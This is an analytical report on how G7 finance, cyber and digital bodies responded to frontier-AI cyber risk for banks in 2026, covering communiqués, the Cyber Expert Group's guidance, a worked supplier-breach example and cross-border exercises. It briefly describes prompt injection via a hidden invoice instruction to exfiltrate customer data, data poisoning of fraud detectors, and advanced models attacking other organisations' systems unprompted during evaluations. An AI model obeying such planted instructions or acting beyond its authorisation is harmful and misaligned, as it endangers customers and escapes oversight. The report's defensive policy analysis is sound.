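In Paris the ministers described what the group was doing, while at Evian the leaders asked it to act. The group's chairs can cite that request when they need staff time or cooperation from other parts of government.

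The leaders at Evian asked the group for less than the Paris communiqué had. They left out the mapping, the only AI task without a qualifier in Paris, and kept the two tasks that the group need do only as appropriate. Perhaps they saw no need to request work that had already begun. They may also have wanted the broad question of AI's risks handled at a higher level, because in the same paragraph they asked finance ministers and governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI with supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies. The leaders' statement does not cancel the mapping, so the Paris text still applies.

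The sentence on cybersecurity agencies is the most useful addition because those agencies sit in a different G7 group. However, the leaders only encouraged a dialogue and did not ask anyone to organise it.

Egypt, Kenya and South Korea also supported the leaders' statement, which included a request about frontier AI. None of the three is a member of the group that would carry out the request. The text that ministers agreed in Paris after consulting partner countries had not mentioned frontier AI.

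Press accounts again made the leaders' statement sound firmer than it was. According to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), the leaders would task finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts with "assessing" how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets. In the statement, the ministers and governors are to discuss these matters, and the cyber experts have a separate, smaller job. Bitter writes that the leaders agreed to "rely on" the group, which is also a slight overstatement.

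Of the measures Katayama had hoped to see decided by then, the leaders' statement omits patching and a united response to an attack. It covers sharing countermeasures only as information sharing, in the same general terms as in Paris. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the models but did not agree on a joint declaration, according to Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards*. Bitter reports that they did agree to share data and to work towards impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. That could eventually help financial authorities judge a new model's hacking ability, but it is a general AI commitment with no link to banks.

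The statement the leaders published was no more specific about cyber defence than the text their finance ministers had signed four weeks earlier. The experts may have worked out measures in that month and kept them confidential.

### Other G7 groups working on the same risk

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which met in Paris on 27 May, consists of the heads of the national cybersecurity agencies or officials in equivalent roles, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Chairs’ statement on G7 Cybersecurity Working Group meeting*. In its declaration, the working group said it aims to improve information sharing and encourage dialogue on standards and best practices, a purpose worded in terms close to those of paragraph 21.

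One of the group's four priorities for the year was a shared understanding of the cybersecurity risks "from and to" advanced AI. Risks from AI include attackers automating more of their work. Risks to AI include poisoning, which means tampering with a model, for instance by corrupting the data it learns from. The agencies' answer was mostly to apply established security principles and modernise systems broadly.

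In mid-May the agencies had also published a list of the minimum contents of a "software bill of materials" for AI, which is an inventory of the components inside an AI system. If someone discovers a flaw in one component, an organisation with such an inventory can quickly check whether it is affected. Italy's and Germany's agencies negotiated the document over two presidencies, according to ANSSI's *G7* (2026), so it was not a reaction to Mythos. It is still the kind of product that paragraph 21 lacks, since a bank could use it when buying an AI system.

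The agencies' other publication was a statement for medium and large organisations in general on moving to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The Cyber Expert Group had published a paper on the same subject for the financial sector in January, and the central banks' Quantum Technologies Working Group published its report, also for finance, in time for the Paris meeting. By the end of May, three G7 bodies had written about preparing for quantum computers.

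The digital and technology ministers met on 29 May, also in Paris. In their declaration (G7, 2026), they recognised that malicious actors might use AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They credited the Cybersecurity Working Group with informing their discussions on AI but did not mention the Cyber Expert Group, even though finance ministers had highlighted its work on frontier AI ten days earlier.

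By the autumn the digital ministers were discussing the risk in more detail. They met online on 20 October, five days after the finance ministers' meeting in Bangkok, which led to plans for tabletop exercises on AI, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). France, as chair, then issued a statement on the security of frontier models. A chair's statement is the host's account of a discussion and carries less weight than a text that every member has agreed to.

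In *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* ("G7 digital ministers: chair's statement on frontier AI safety, with a dedicated high-level group as an option"), the Japanese news editor Akinai (2026) summarises the chair's statement from the Japanese government's provisional translation. The statement covers cybersecurity problems, unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control over a model, and deliberate misuse. The ministers discussed how developers could reduce these risks at every stage, including before releasing a model. France also concluded that G7 members needed to coordinate how they understand and identify risks and incidents involving frontier models, and how they share information about them.

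The statement includes the option of a dedicated high-level group to improve coordination between the G7's tracks, including during a serious, fast-moving development that affects several sectors. The ministers did not decide to create one. Akinai stresses that the group was only one of several options they considered, all building on existing channels.

A footnote lists four such channels: the digital and technology ministers' own working group, the Cybersecurity Working Group, the Cyber Expert Group, and the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, which belongs to the foreign ministers' track. France thus formally acknowledged the Cyber Expert Group's role, five months after the digital ministers had omitted it.

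Some governments were also looking beyond these four. On 22 June, five days after Evian, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) warned in a joint statement that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated in months. The Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so only three G7 countries took part. Katayama had said in May that the Five Eyes came up in the ministers' discussion as one possible framework for a coordinated response.

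In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his G7 counterparts about creating an international "technology stability board" to evaluate AI models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). A week earlier, Prime Minister Mark Carney had suggested a body similar to the Financial Stability Board. If such a board could test a model's hacking ability in advance, it would give bank supervisors a warning that the Cyber Expert Group has no power to demand.

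### Whether the division of labour is clear

The groups have different members. The Cyber Expert Group includes bank supervisors, and the Cybersecurity Working Group includes the heads of national cybersecurity agencies. The digital track includes officials responsible for AI policy, who deal with the companies that build the models.

The division of tasks is much less clear. Finance ministers, cybersecurity agencies and digital ministers all put information sharing about AI on their agendas in 2026, but none of their texts specifies who should share what with whom. If a developer found that its newest model could break into a program used by hundreds of banks, it would probably tell the software's maker and its own country's cybersecurity agency. The Paris and Evian texts don't specify how the news would then reach a bank supervisor in another G7 country, or which of the four channels should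 carry it.

Some overlap is unavoidable, and it can help, since much of the risk to banks comes through suppliers and networks outside the financial authorities' reach. Officials can also talk to each other even if no communiqué mentions it. But the leaders' call for dialogue in June and the proposal for a high-level group in October suggest that G7 governments did not think the existing links were good enough.

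The Cyber Expert Group has one advantage over the other three channels. In their statement, the leaders asked it by name to work on frontier AI, but referred to the cybersecurity agencies only in general terms. On that basis, the group could take the lead on anything that concerns banks, but it would still need the agencies' intelligence and the developers' cooperation.

In 2027 the United States will hold the G7 presidency and take over the Cybersecurity Working Group while co-chairing the Cyber Expert Group. American officials will then be well placed to connect the two groups, if their government wants to.

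## The group's general guidance on cyber resilience, 2016 to January 2026

When the group published its statement on AI in 2025, it had been writing general guidance on cyberattacks for nearly ten years. Banks and supervisors would also turn to that guidance if attackers used a frontier model.

### The eight elements of 2016

The first Fundamental Elements take up only a few pages. The G7 (2016) recommended eight things to financial firms and public authorities:

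1. **Strategy and framework:** a plan for managing cyber risk that suits the organisation's size and the threats it faces.
2. **Governance:** clear responsibilities, and a board that decides how much cyber risk to accept.
3. **Risk and control assessment:** working out which activities matter most, what they depend on and what protects them.
4. **Monitoring:** detecting incidents quickly and testing whether defences work.
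5. **Response:** containing an incident and telling regulators, police, customers and others who need to know.
6. **Recovery:** restoring systems and fixing the vulnerabilities that the attackers used.
7. **Information sharing:** exchanging reliable, usable information about threats, vulnerabilities, incidents and responses.
8. **Continuous learning:** revising all of this as threats and technology change.

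Under the third element, authorities should also map the critical functions of their financial systems, such as payments and deposit-taking, to find single points of failure. A country that has done so has part of what it needs for the mapping in the Paris communiqué, but it still needs to assess how AI changes the attacks on those functions.

The seventh element, on information sharing, covers much of what the ministers asked for in Paris. Under it, firms and authorities should share technical details, such as how attackers exploited a vulnerability, with partners inside and outside finance, and remove whatever prevents them from sharing. The wording is broad enough for those partners to include AI developers. But it offers no guidance on the hardest case that Mythos created, a serious flaw that has no patch yet. Telling hundreds of banks about such a flaw lets them take precautions but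 makes a leak to attackers more likely.

### Testing, suppliers and ransomware, 2017 to 2022

In 2017 the group addressed how supervisors, auditors and firms themselves can judge whether the eight elements are working. *G-7 Fundamental Elements for Effective Assessment of Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* describes five signs of a mature firm and five features of a good assessment. One sign of maturity is that managers accept that disruption will happen, and so invest in recovery as well as in keeping intruders out. Assessors should choose methods that make a firm demonstrate its abilities, and not rely only on reading its policies.

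The most demanding of these methods is threat-led penetration testing, a staged attack that copies the techniques of real attackers. *G-7 Fundamental Elements for Threat-Led Penetration Testing* (2018) explains how to run one. A specialist company first studies who might attack the bank and how. A "red team" then tries to break in, while the bank's own defenders, the "blue team", do not know that a test is under way. A "white team" coordinates the test and can stop it if it threatens real services. Afterwards, the bank agrees a plan with its supervisor to fix the weaknesses. The group also wanted authorities in different countries to accept each other's results, so that an international bank would not have to repeat the test for each of them.

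Because frontier models are improving so quickly, a test that copies a known attacker's old methods may be too easy. A criminal gang with mediocre skills last year may be far more capable with a new model. Testers could correct for this by using the new models too.

Also in 2018, the group published guidance on suppliers, *G-7 Fundamental Elements for Third Party Cyber Risk Management*. It covers the whole relationship with a supplier, from checks before a contract to plans for replacing one that fails. It also covers concentration risk, which arises when many firms rely on the same supplier.

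The G7 (2022) revised this guidance to cover suppliers' own suppliers. Banks could, for example, ask for a software bill of materials. The revision also added a seventh element for the suppliers themselves, who should tell customers about serious incidents and plans to stop supporting a product. The Bundesbank attributed the update to banks' growing use of technology suppliers and to new forms of attack through them. Because the guidance is voluntary, a bank that wants this information has to secure it by contract, which is easier for large banks.

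The *G-7 Fundamental Elements of Cyber Exercise Programmes* (2020) advises organisations to plan exercises over several years, so that each one builds on the last. Each exercise should end with a report that gives every fix an owner and a target date. Organisers who notice a gap while writing the scenario may do better to leave it for the participants to discover.

In October 2022 the group also published a paper applying the eight elements to ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's systems or data until the victim pays. The G7 (2022) blamed most successful attacks on basic lapses, including slow or incomplete patching. It warned that attackers may infect a firm's backups long before they reveal themselves, so that restoring the data also restores the infection. It also warned that the specialist companies that help victims may not have enough staff when an attack hits many organisations.

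### Three papers from July 2025 to January 2026

After a cyber attack, other firms may cut their links to the victim to protect themselves, and they then need to know when it is safe to restore them. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) published guidance on this in July 2025. Its *Reconnection Framework Best Practice* divides the work into five phases: assess, remediate, assure, reconnect and recover. Each phase ends with an outcome that the victim should reach before moving on, although some of the work can overlap.

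The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Reconnection Framework Best Practice Technical Annex* (2026) added the practical detail on 31 July 2026, ten weeks after the Paris communiqué. It also introduced an earlier phase, disconnection. The annex applies to all kinds of cyber incidents and does not single out AI.

The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 Fundamental Elements of Collective Cyber Incident Response and Recovery* (December 2025) contains ten elements for setting up, using and maintaining a standing arrangement for authorities, financial firms and important suppliers to handle an incident together. Members should agree in advance what would activate the arrangement, how to coordinate public statements and how to keep in touch if the usual telecoms fail. They should also prepare possible responses, such as temporarily closing the banks. The group warned that a crisis that starts at a supplier may spread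 faster than others.

The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Advancing a Coordinated Roadmap for the Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (January 2026) describes six phases for replacing encryption that quantum computers could break, beginning with awareness and an inventory of where a firm uses encryption. It suggests 2035 as the overall target and 2030–32 for the most critical systems. Firms have a reason to start early because attackers can copy encrypted data now and read it once a powerful enough quantum computer exists.

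Unlike the other papers, the roadmap gives target years, though the group called them "non-authoritative". The group could suggest a timetable because many governments and standards bodies had already settled on similar dates. Frontier models are improving so quickly that there is far less time to prepare for them.

### A worked example: from a supplier's breach to safe reconnection

Suppose dozens of banks use the same supplier's software to prepare payments. Attackers break into the supplier and hide malicious code in an update. One bank installs the update the same evening, which lets the attackers into the systems that send its payment instructions. The other banks are still testing the update.

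If the bank followed the third-party guidance, it has an inventory listing this supplier, the systems the supplier can reach and the data the supplier holds. The contract requires the supplier to report incidents. When the supplier discovers the break-in and warns its customers, the bank knows which systems and data to check.

The operator of the national payment system and the other banks now have to decide whether to cut the bank off. According to the G7 Cyber Expert Group, good reasons include signs that the attackers are still in the bank's systems and the risk that further payments will be hard to reconcile later. Fear of infection may be a weaker reason, because many firms already have controls that greatly reduce that risk. The operator can stop exchanging payments with the bank, remove the bank's access to its platform or switch off the systems that exchange data with it. In this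 case it removes the bank's access.

Next the bank assesses the damage by working out how the attackers got in and what they changed. It tells the operator and other banks when the incident happened, which services it affected and what remains to be done. It also shares "indicators of compromise", which are traces such as unusual outgoing traffic that other banks can search for in their own systems.

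Sharing these traces helps most if attackers need weeks to move from one victim to the next, though the group never wrote that they do. If attackers can use the supplier's access against every customer in one night, many of the warnings will arrive too late. The group's papers on reconnection and collective response set no deadlines for sharing such information.

To remediate, the bank takes the affected systems offline, removes the malicious code and rebuilds the systems from trusted copies. It has to check those copies first, because the attackers may have infected its backups. It also patches other systems that are vulnerable to the same attack, and tests that its data and software are intact.

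The annex suggests making sure that no other changes or incidents could interfere with the restoration. This is sensible in normal conditions, but it may be impossible if AI models have just uncovered thousands of flaws, as Bailey feared, because the bank and its suppliers will be constantly installing urgent patches. Attackers with a capable model could also look for a second way in while the bank is still closing the first.

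The bank then has to convince the others that it is safe. A senior person responsible for its security or operations signs an attestation, a formal statement of what the bank has done. It can include the cause of the attack, evidence that the attackers are gone, test results and a list of unfinished work. An independent incident-response company usually supports these claims. Its full forensic report tends to take longer, and most firms do not consider it necessary for deciding whether to reconnect. Business managers at each firm normally make that decision, with advice from their security staff.

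To reconnect, the bank and the operator first sort out payments that were corrupted or in progress when the link went down. They then exchange low-value test payments, ideally on a test system and then on the live system outside working hours. They also prepare a plan to reverse the reconnection if something goes wrong. If the tests succeed, the bank restores its other links, starting with its most important partners, and everyone watches the traffic more closely than usual for an agreed period. Recovery is complete when services are back to normal and the incident teams can stand down.

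Most of these steps would work just as well if an AI model had found the flaw. The number of victims is a bigger difficulty, because the group wrote the framework around one compromised organisation and its many clients. If fifty banks had installed the update that evening, each would be waiting for assurance from the others while trying to provide its own. They would also compete for the same incident-response companies and overnight testing slots.

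The group anticipated part of this problem. The annex suggests that organisations serving regulated firms keep relationships with several response companies, although this helps less if they all call the same few. It also advises a victim to decide which partners to reconnect first, but does not help a payment operator choose which of fifty banks to readmit first. The members of a collective response arrangement would be the natural group to agree on that order, and they would need to do so before an attack.

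### Have authorities and firms adopted the guidance?

Doubts about the papers' value date back to the first one, which the trade newspaper American Banker reported under the headline *Banks Get (Yet Another) Cybersecurity Framework, This Time from G-7*. Banks already had to follow national rules, and they could ignore another set of voluntary principles without penalty.

Supporters can reply that binding rules have drawn on the principles. The best evidence is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act. Its introduction names the group's 2018 paper on penetration testing as an example of the "relevant international standards" that financial firms should use to test their systems. (The law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces the introduction in *Chapter IV*, its edition of the rules on testing.) The act requires the firms that authorities select to undergo a penetration test on their live systems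 at least every three years. Supervisors can ask for more frequent tests, which may be necessary now that the models improve within months. In some cases, several banks can test a shared supplier together, which would suit the supplier in the example above.

However, the EU might well have required these tests without the G7. The European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks published a testing framework, TIBER-EU, in May 2018, five months before the group's paper. The law requires regulators to base the detailed standards on TIBER-EU. It mentions the G7 paper only in its introduction, which is not binding. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) explains how the largest euro-area banks should use TIBER-EU for the compulsory tests. Since some of the same central banks belong to the group, its paper probably reflected European practice as much as it influenced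 it.

The group's more distinctive aim was for countries to accept each other's test results. EU law now provides for this among member states, but there is less sign of it outside the EU. *Comparing the TIBER-EU Framework with Other Established Non-EU TLPT Frameworks* (2026), published by Malta's financial supervisor, the MFSA, compares the European framework with four others, including Britain's CBEST and Canada's I-CRT. So eight years after the group's paper, G7 members still had separate testing frameworks.

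The G7 Cyber Expert Group took its ideas on reconnection mainly from firms. Its guidance drew on a framework published in March 2023 by the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a British industry body, and another published that November by SIFMA, an American association of securities firms. The G7 group also cited the 2024 rules of the Options Clearing Corporation, which processes American options trades. Those rules predate the group's guidance and already required an attestation before a firm could reconnect, a binding requirement of the kind the group recommends.

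SIFMA and FSSCC's *Reconnection Framework* (2025), an updated American version published in December, is meant for broad adoption across the industry. The group then drew on the two organisations' joint work for its 2026 annex. Firms clearly find such frameworks useful, and the group can bring them to countries whose industries have not written their own. But this history does not show that any firm changed its practice because of the G7 version.

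The group's papers have rarely led to much change by themselves, but they are still relevant because they gather practices that some members already use and give the others an agreed text to work from. A supervisor can also raise a principle with a bank long before it becomes law, though outsiders seldom see those conversations.

The slower route, through legislation, is poorly suited to frontier AI. The EU's testing requirement took effect in January 2025, more than six years after the group's paper on testing. If best practices on frontier AI became law at the same pace, they would not bind European banks until 2032 or later.

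## The group's 2025 statement on AI and cybersecurity

The ministers in Paris probably meant the group's five-page AI statement when they referred to "past work" (G7 Cyber Expert Group, 2025). The statement is dated September 2025, and HM Treasury published it on 6 October, six months before Anthropic announced Mythos. It covers generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It does not use the word "frontier" or name any AI model or developer.

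### AI as a defence, a weapon and a target

The group described the effects of AI on cybersecurity under three headings, with a few short examples under each.

The group wrote that AI can help defenders by noticing patterns in large amounts of data that people would miss. If a bank employee's account normally opens a few dozen customer files a day and one night starts copying thousands, software that has learned the account's usual behaviour can raise an alert or cut off access within seconds. The group also expected AI to detect fraud, monitor suppliers and summarise incidents for security staff. AI could also find vulnerabilities and help a bank decide which to patch first.

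Under existing risks, the statement covers criminals who use AI to commit the same crimes faster and on a larger scale. For example, a fraudster who might once have sent the same clumsy email to thousands of bank employees can use a language model to send each of them a different message that mentions a real colleague and a current project, then follow up with a fake recording of the manager's voice. The group also thought AI might create malicious software that keeps changing to avoid detection, which would make attacks easier for less skilled criminals.

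The last heading is about attacks on AI systems themselves. One method is data poisoning, in which criminals might get fraudulent payments labelled as genuine in the data used to train a bank's fraud detector. The detector may then let similar payments through. Another is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read. For example, an invoice might contain a hidden instruction for the bank's AI assistant to send out customers' account details. The group also listed data leaks, which can happen without any attacker when an employee pastes a confidential document into a public chatbot.

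These risks need different defences. A bank can limit prompt injection by restricting what its AI assistant can do, or by not having one, but avoiding AI does not protect it from criminals who use AI.

### What the group asked of firms and authorities

The G7 Cyber Expert Group suggested that financial firms consider seven questions:

- Do the firm's governance arrangements respond to new AI risks?
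- Do its AI systems follow the principle of building in security from the start?
- Has it vetted its data sources, and does it track where its data came from?
- Does it log and review anomalies and unusual cases?
- Can its systems withstand impersonation and fraud that use AI?
- Do its incident plans cover both attacks that use AI and incidents specific to AI systems?
- How will it get enough expertise to evaluate and monitor its use of AI?

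Only the questions on impersonation and incident plans are plainly about attackers who use AI. Most of the others concern the firm's own AI systems. The reading list at the end has the same emphasis. Its eleven laws, frameworks and guides include the EU's AI Act and a British and American guide to developing AI securely, but none is mainly about protecting ordinary software from attackers who use AI. That emphasis was reasonable in 2025, when firms were building AI into more of their operations, but Mythos has since drawn attention to a danger that banks face whether or not they use AI.

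The group offered authorities four strategies. They could improve their own understanding of AI-specific cyber risks, encourage firms' leaders to take an interest, and add AI to existing risk management. They could also talk to technology firms, academics and the financial industry to keep track of what AI can do.

Contact with developers turned out to matter most, because they were the first to know what Mythos could do. That contact still seems to have been limited in the spring of 2026. According to Katayama, the US Treasury was still working out protocols with the leading developers in May.

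The statement sets no regulatory expectations, so a supervisor cannot fault a bank merely for ignoring it. It is mild even as voluntary advice, because it lists questions but gives no answers. The law-firm blog Regulation Tomorrow reprinted the questions word for word. MLex's *G7 warns finance ministers, central banks of AI cyber risks, opportunities* (2025) described the group as urging authorities to be more proactive but stopping short of guidance.

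The group's January 2026 quantum roadmap has the same disclaimer but is much more specific. It gives target years, and the group also committed to monitoring progress and coordinating with international standard-setters, according to Digital Policy Alert. On AI, the group promised only to keep advancing dialogue among G7 members.

### How well the group anticipated the risks of 2026

In its 2025 statement, the group predicted that AI would "facilitate, accelerate, and broaden" attackers' use of vulnerabilities and lower the skill they needed. Both predictions fit what Anthropic reported about Mythos in April 2026.

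The group correctly named "automated exploit development" as a danger, but its example was less accurate because it described an earlier and less harmful stage of an attack. In the example, attackers use reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for success, to search networks and software packages. This would speed up reconnaissance, the stage at which attackers work out what a target uses and where it might be weak. Someone would still have to write the exploit, which Mythos could do itself.

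The group saw that an incident at one widely used AI provider could affect many financial firms. Its test of how critical a service is and how easily customers can replace it is useful even without a cyberattack. When Anthropic shut down two models on the US government's orders in June 2026, a bank using one to draft routine memos could have waited, but a bank relying on one to check payments for fraud would have needed a substitute the same day.

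The 2025 statement mentions system-wide disruption only in connection with AI providers. In May 2026, however, the authorities were more worried about the ordinary software that banks share, such as operating systems and browsers.

The group did not discuss what happens when AI finds thousands of flaws at once. It presented defenders' discovery of flaws purely as a benefit, but discovery helps only if someone can fix the flaws in time. A bank that had followed every suggestion in the statement by April 2026 would have had well-secured AI assistants, better fraud detection and an updated incident plan. If its suppliers had then released forty urgent patches in a week, it could have used AI to rank them, but the statement would not have helped it decide how much testing to skip, which services to interrupt or what to do about a flaw that had no patch.

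The statement also does not address the shrinking time banks have to patch new flaws. The group wrote that AI could speed up attacks and that some AI defences could respond "at machine speed", but it did not estimate how soon attackers exploit a new flaw or suggest how soon banks should install a patch. It warned against weak human oversight without explaining how people could supervise defences that act within seconds.

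The group asked readers to use the statement alongside its Fundamental Elements, which cover patching and suppliers. But its 2022 paper on ransomware treated slow patching as a basic lapse, although even a well-run bank can fall behind if patches arrive faster than it can test them.

The statement does not address unequal access to the strongest models either. The group came closest when it warned that firms without AI expertise "may be disproportionately vulnerable". In April 2026, Japan's largest banks could hire specialists, but they could not use Mythos without Anthropic's permission. The omission is understandable, since in 2025 developers mostly sold their best models to the public.

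The group's tone was also much calmer than that of the Five Eyes intelligence agencies nine months later. The group mostly wrote about what AI "could" or "may" do, and did not say when. In June 2026 the agencies wrote that frontier models would probably "exceed current industry expectations", according to The Next Web's *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away*.

### What mapping, sharing and best practices would add

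The 2025 statement already outlines AI's risks and opportunities in simple terms, so another list of examples would add little. It does not show which risks are most likely, which financial services they threaten or how soon. The group could start with one program that many banks use to send payments. It could estimate how long a current model needs to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in that program, and how long the supplier and the banks need to write, test and install a patch. If the model needs one day and the patch takes two weeks, the banks are exposed for 13 days. The group could also estimate how many such flaws the supplier would find before attackers did if it had the same model. It would have to update these estimates whenever a much stronger model appeared.

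An up-to-date list of risks would also need to include unintended incidents. During security evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI, advanced models engaged in unauthorised activity against other organisations' systems, as Martin reported in September. None of the statement's three headings covers a model that attacks a company without being told to. At most, the group remarked that poorly trained or poorly governed models "may behave unpredictably".

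The main change on information sharing is that the group itself is to improve it under the Paris text. In 2025, the group encouraged firms, authorities and developers to talk to one another.

Sharing information also requires more than the "public-private dialogue" the group had recommended. A bank facing an attack needs to know which program has the flaw and how to protect itself until a patch is ready, whereas even a yearly conference would count as dialogue. MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026) summarised the Evian statement as a call for regulators, banks and technology companies to share information. If the group took that approach, it would have to decide which banks learn of an unpatched flaw, and when. The 2025 statement is marked "TLP:CLEAR", which means anyone may pass it on. The same system has stricter markings that the group could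 use for sensitive details.

Best practices could help answer the group's seven questions. One question was whether firms had updated their incident plans for attacks that use AI. A best practice here might be one bank's procedure for emergency patches, setting out who can approve shorter testing, which systems come first and how to undo a patch that fails. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) had already written detailed advice of this kind on reconnecting after an attack, and left firms free to adapt it. Work on best practices is probably the task that would help banks most directly, since they could use the results without waiting for a new law or a new channel between governments.

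None of the three tasks would by itself give a bank access to a restricted model such as Mythos, and a bank without that access would have little use for advice on searching for flaws with it.

### Has the group published anything on frontier AI since?

There is no public sign that the group issued another paper on AI between the Paris meeting and the autumn of 2026. When it announced its latest exercise on 31 July, it listed three recent publications: the 2025 AI statement, the reconnection framework and the quantum roadmap. The U.S. Treasury and the Bank of Canada (2026) published this list, and Japan's Financial Services Agency (2026) included it in a translation dated 5 August.

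However, the list leaves out the December 2025 paper on collective incident response and the technical annex on reconnection, which the group published on the same day as the list. A newer AI paper could therefore also be missing. But the ministers had singled out frontier AI only ten weeks earlier, so it would have been odd to include the 2025 statement and leave out a newer paper on frontier AI. The Bank of Canada's version of the announcement mentions AI only in the title of the 2025 statement.

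In October the ministers and governors planned exercises on AI risks, and EconoTimes mentioned no new paper when it reported the plan. That month the Financial Stability Board published its final report on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly, as the Bank of Japan announced on its website. The board is separate from the G7 group, and its report is closer in subject to the 2025 statement's questions about firms' own AI than to the task the ministers described in Paris.

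The group may be keeping its map confidential. That is a less convincing explanation for the lack of best practices, because banks need to see them to use them.

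## Cross-border exercises and the planned AI drills

On 18 May 2026, the day the ministers and governors met in Paris, the group finished one of its cross-border coordination exercises, a simulation in which the G7's financial authorities practised responding together to a large cyberattack. In October, Japan's finance minister announced that the G7 would also hold drills on AI.

### How a cross-border exercise works

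The organisers first decide what they want to test, such as whether authorities in seven countries can agree on a public statement within two hours. They then write a scenario in which the participants have to try to do it. In its 2020 guidance on exercises, the G7 suggested inviting lawyers, press officers, police and telecoms companies as well as technical staff, because each sees the problem differently.

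In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes a situation and asks the participants what they would do, and nobody touches equipment. In a functional exercise, staff carry out their real duties in a simulated setting, for example by phoning the people they would phone in a crisis. A full-scale exercise involves everyone from senior managers to individual employees and takes far more time and money.

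Suppose the scenario begins at 9 a.m. in Paris, when a French bank tells its supervisor that its payment records no longer match its customers' balances. At noon, a German clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers of securities, reports the same problem. French officials have to decide whether two cases are enough to warn the rest of the G7, and whether the law allows them to name the bank. It is 6 a.m. in Washington and 7 p.m. in Tokyo, so the exercise also tests whether officials there can be reached outside office hours.

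During the exercise, the organisers can add events, which planners call "injects". A newspaper might report that cash machines are failing in Milan, or a rumour might spread that a healthy Canadian bank is the next victim. If American officials announce that markets will open as usual while European officials are discussing whether to close theirs, depositors will hear contradictory messages. The organisers can also use injects to steer participants back to the procedure the exercise is meant to test.

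Afterwards, the participants give their first impressions in a short debriefing. Assessors then review the record of the exercise to judge whether participants understood the problem, followed their own procedures, dealt with the problem effectively, and knew what the others were doing and why. The last is probably the hardest when the others are in six different countries. The results go into an after-action report, but the group has not published any of these reports for its large exercises.

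### The exercises of 2019, 2024 and 2026

| | 2019 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 4–6 June | 17 April | Ended on 18 May |
| Financial authorities | 24 expected | 23 | Number not given |
| Private firms | From France, Germany, Italy and Japan | Yes, countries not given | Not mentioned |
| Scenario | Malicious software in a technical component used widely in finance | Large attack on market infrastructure and other targets in every G7 jurisdiction | Large attack across all G7 jurisdictions |
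| Specific lessons published | None | None | None |

The Banque de France organised the 2019 exercise, the first of its kind at G7 level, during France's previous presidency. The figure of 24 authorities comes from a Reuters story by Thomas (2019), published a month beforehand, so the final number may have differed. Officials told Thomas that they wanted to show how an attack in one country would affect the others. In July, the French Economy Ministry (2019) gave the dates of the exercise and listed learning from it among its goals for that month's finance meeting.

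The 2019 scenario is still relevant, because malicious software in a shared component causes much the same problems as an AI model finding a flaw in one.

In *Cybersecurity*, a speech given as governor of the Banque de France, Villeroy de Galhau (2019) said the purpose of the exercise was to assess "our ability to exchange information and take collective decisions". The organisers had designed a communication protocol for it, which suggests that the authorities sent each other messages rather than only talking around a table. Villeroy de Galhau also admitted that authorities shared little information about cyber threats in practice, because it was sensitive and they did not trust one another enough. Exercises can help, since officials who have already worked together are more likely to contact one another.

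According to the G7's *Chair's Summary* (2019), ministers and governors agreed in July 2019 to learn from the exercise and set up a programme of further exercises. They did not disclose what had gone wrong. The 2020 guidance is the closest thing to a published lesson, because Villeroy de Galhau had said that general principles should follow the exercise. But it gives advice for any organisation and does not describe how the 24 authorities performed.

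The 2024 exercise came almost five years after the first and built on smaller simulations and workshops, according to the Banque de France's *G7 Cyber Expert Group conducts cross-border coordination exercise in the financial sector* (2024). This time the simulated attack targeted financial market infrastructure, the systems that process payments and settle trades. Britain sent staff from the Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England, according to UKAuthority's *Treasury and FCA staff complete G7 cyber exercise*. The exercises also test coordination within each country, since a country with several authorities taking part has to settle its own position before it can agree on one with other countries.

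The group disclosed less about the 2026 exercise than the Banque de France had about the 2024 one, and took ten weeks to announce it instead of six days. According to the G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026), the sessions tested "key improvements" in incident response, recovery and crisis communication that had come out of earlier simulations and workshops. Testing earlier lessons is the right way to use a series of exercises, but the group did not say what the improvements were, whether they had worked, or what criteria it used to call the exercise successful.

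In the announcement, Clare Lombardelli, a Deputy Governor of the Bank of England, said she wanted authorities to have "the right tools and resources" to respond together. In the Bank of Canada's version, Finance Minister François-Philippe Champagne credited such exercises with improving information sharing, but neither official gave an example.

### The long-term exercise strategy

News of a long-term exercise strategy came with the 2026 results. The strategy is meant to make the simulations more frequent and more consistent. The group has not published it, so outsiders do not know how often the group plans to hold simulations or whether the strategy includes smaller drills.

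The frequency of exercises matters more than it used to. The last two were about two years apart. At the rate the British government's AI testers estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own would grow more than thirtyfold in that time, leaving officials prepared for much less capable attackers than they would face.

In 2020, the G7 advised organisers to review their priorities as threats change, but warned that too many changes make it hard to tell whether anyone is improving. Organisers could adapt to new threats and still measure improvement by keeping the tasks the same and speeding up the attack. For example, the authorities could practise warning one another and agreeing on a public statement every year, but with less time to do it whenever a much stronger model appeared.

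### Was AI part of the 2026 scenario?

None of the public accounts mentions AI in the exercise scenario. The group's own release, the U.S. Treasury's shorter version, the Canadian text and the Financial Services Agency's Japanese translation, *G7 サイバー・エキスパート・グループによる 2026 年クロスボーダー協調演習実施* (2026), all describe a large cyberattack but don't explain how the attackers got in.

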